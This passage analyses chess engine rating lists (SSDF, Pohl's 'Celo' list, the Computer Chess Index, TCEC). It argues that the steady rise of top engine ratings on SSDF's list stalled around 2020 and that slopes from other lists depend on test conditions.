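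Pohl sets the level of his own list by fixing Stockfish 19 at 3905, and he calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo. He explains that engines have had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since they became stronger than people. The separate name is sensible because a rating of 3905 predicts results only against the engines he tests, in the openings he uses.

### The line after 2020

SSDF's year-end leaders were rated 3573 in 2020, 3578 in 2021, 3581 in 2022 and 3586 in 2023, a rise of about 4 points a year. In the seven years before that, the top rating had risen by 47 points a year. Lc0 0.29.0 was the first program on the list to pass 3600. It was rated 3610 after 297 games in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, but by the end of the year, after 600 games, its rating had dropped to 3586.

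The top engines had become almost impossible to tell apart by rating. In December 2023 the first ten entries were within 30 points of each other, and each had a margin of error of 25 to 50 points. A year earlier, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) gave Stockfish 15 exactly the same rating as Stockfish 13, while version 15 is 59 to 98 points ahead in the index.

SSDF had used the same eight-core machine since 2017, so old hardware may explain part of the standstill, as in earlier pauses. One reader commenting on Sandin's report asked for a processor about four times as fast. But a new machine would probably not have restored the trend. If the top rating had risen by 49 points a year from 2020, it would have reached about 3720 by the end of 2023, 134 points above the actual figure. The previous change of machine, from four cores to eight, added an average of only 54 points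 for the five engine versions that Sandin lists on both, compared with 142 points for the change before that. The top rating had also risen by 167 points between 2017 and 2020 without a change of machine.

SSDF stopped publishing its rating list after 2023. CEGT, a volunteer group whose lists might replace it, had frozen several of them by March 2026 because it had no one to run them. The remaining sources give widely different estimates of the yearly rating gain.

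| List | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| SSDF, year-end leader | 2020–2023 | 4 |
| Computer Chess Index, 144-second games | 2020–2026 | 25 |
| Pohl, Stockfish 16 to 19 | 2023–2026 | 30 |
| Computer Chess Index, 8-second games | 2020–2026 | 42 |
| TCEC, Stockfish 13 to the version of 2025 | 2021–2025 | about 45 |

The last row comes from Chessdom's *New record*, which reports on the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition on powerful hardware. Stockfish had reached 3707 there by about April 2025, compared with 3522 for Stockfish 13, the benchmark. This rise almost exactly matches the old slope. However, better hardware may account for some of it, and TCEC's organizers have good reason to avoid dull openings because the competition is meant to find a winner.

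Stockfish has kept improving. Each major version since 16 has beaten its predecessor in Pohl's tests, and by late November 2026 the best development version was rated 3920, 15 points above Stockfish 19, with a margin of error of 9 points. But this improvement now has almost no effect on results in slow games from ordinary openings. On the only list that measured the whole trend from the 1980s by a single method, the linear rise ended in about 2020.

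Adding a newer list to the end of that line would not validly extend it, because the slope depends on the test conditions. Shorter games or sharper openings would produce a steeper slope from the same programs, and a tester could restore the rise of 45 points a year by choosing the right conditions. The flat stretch also doesn't establish that engines are close to perfect play. Programs that make the same kinds of mistakes can draw with each other for years, until one of them becomes able to exploit a mistake the others share.
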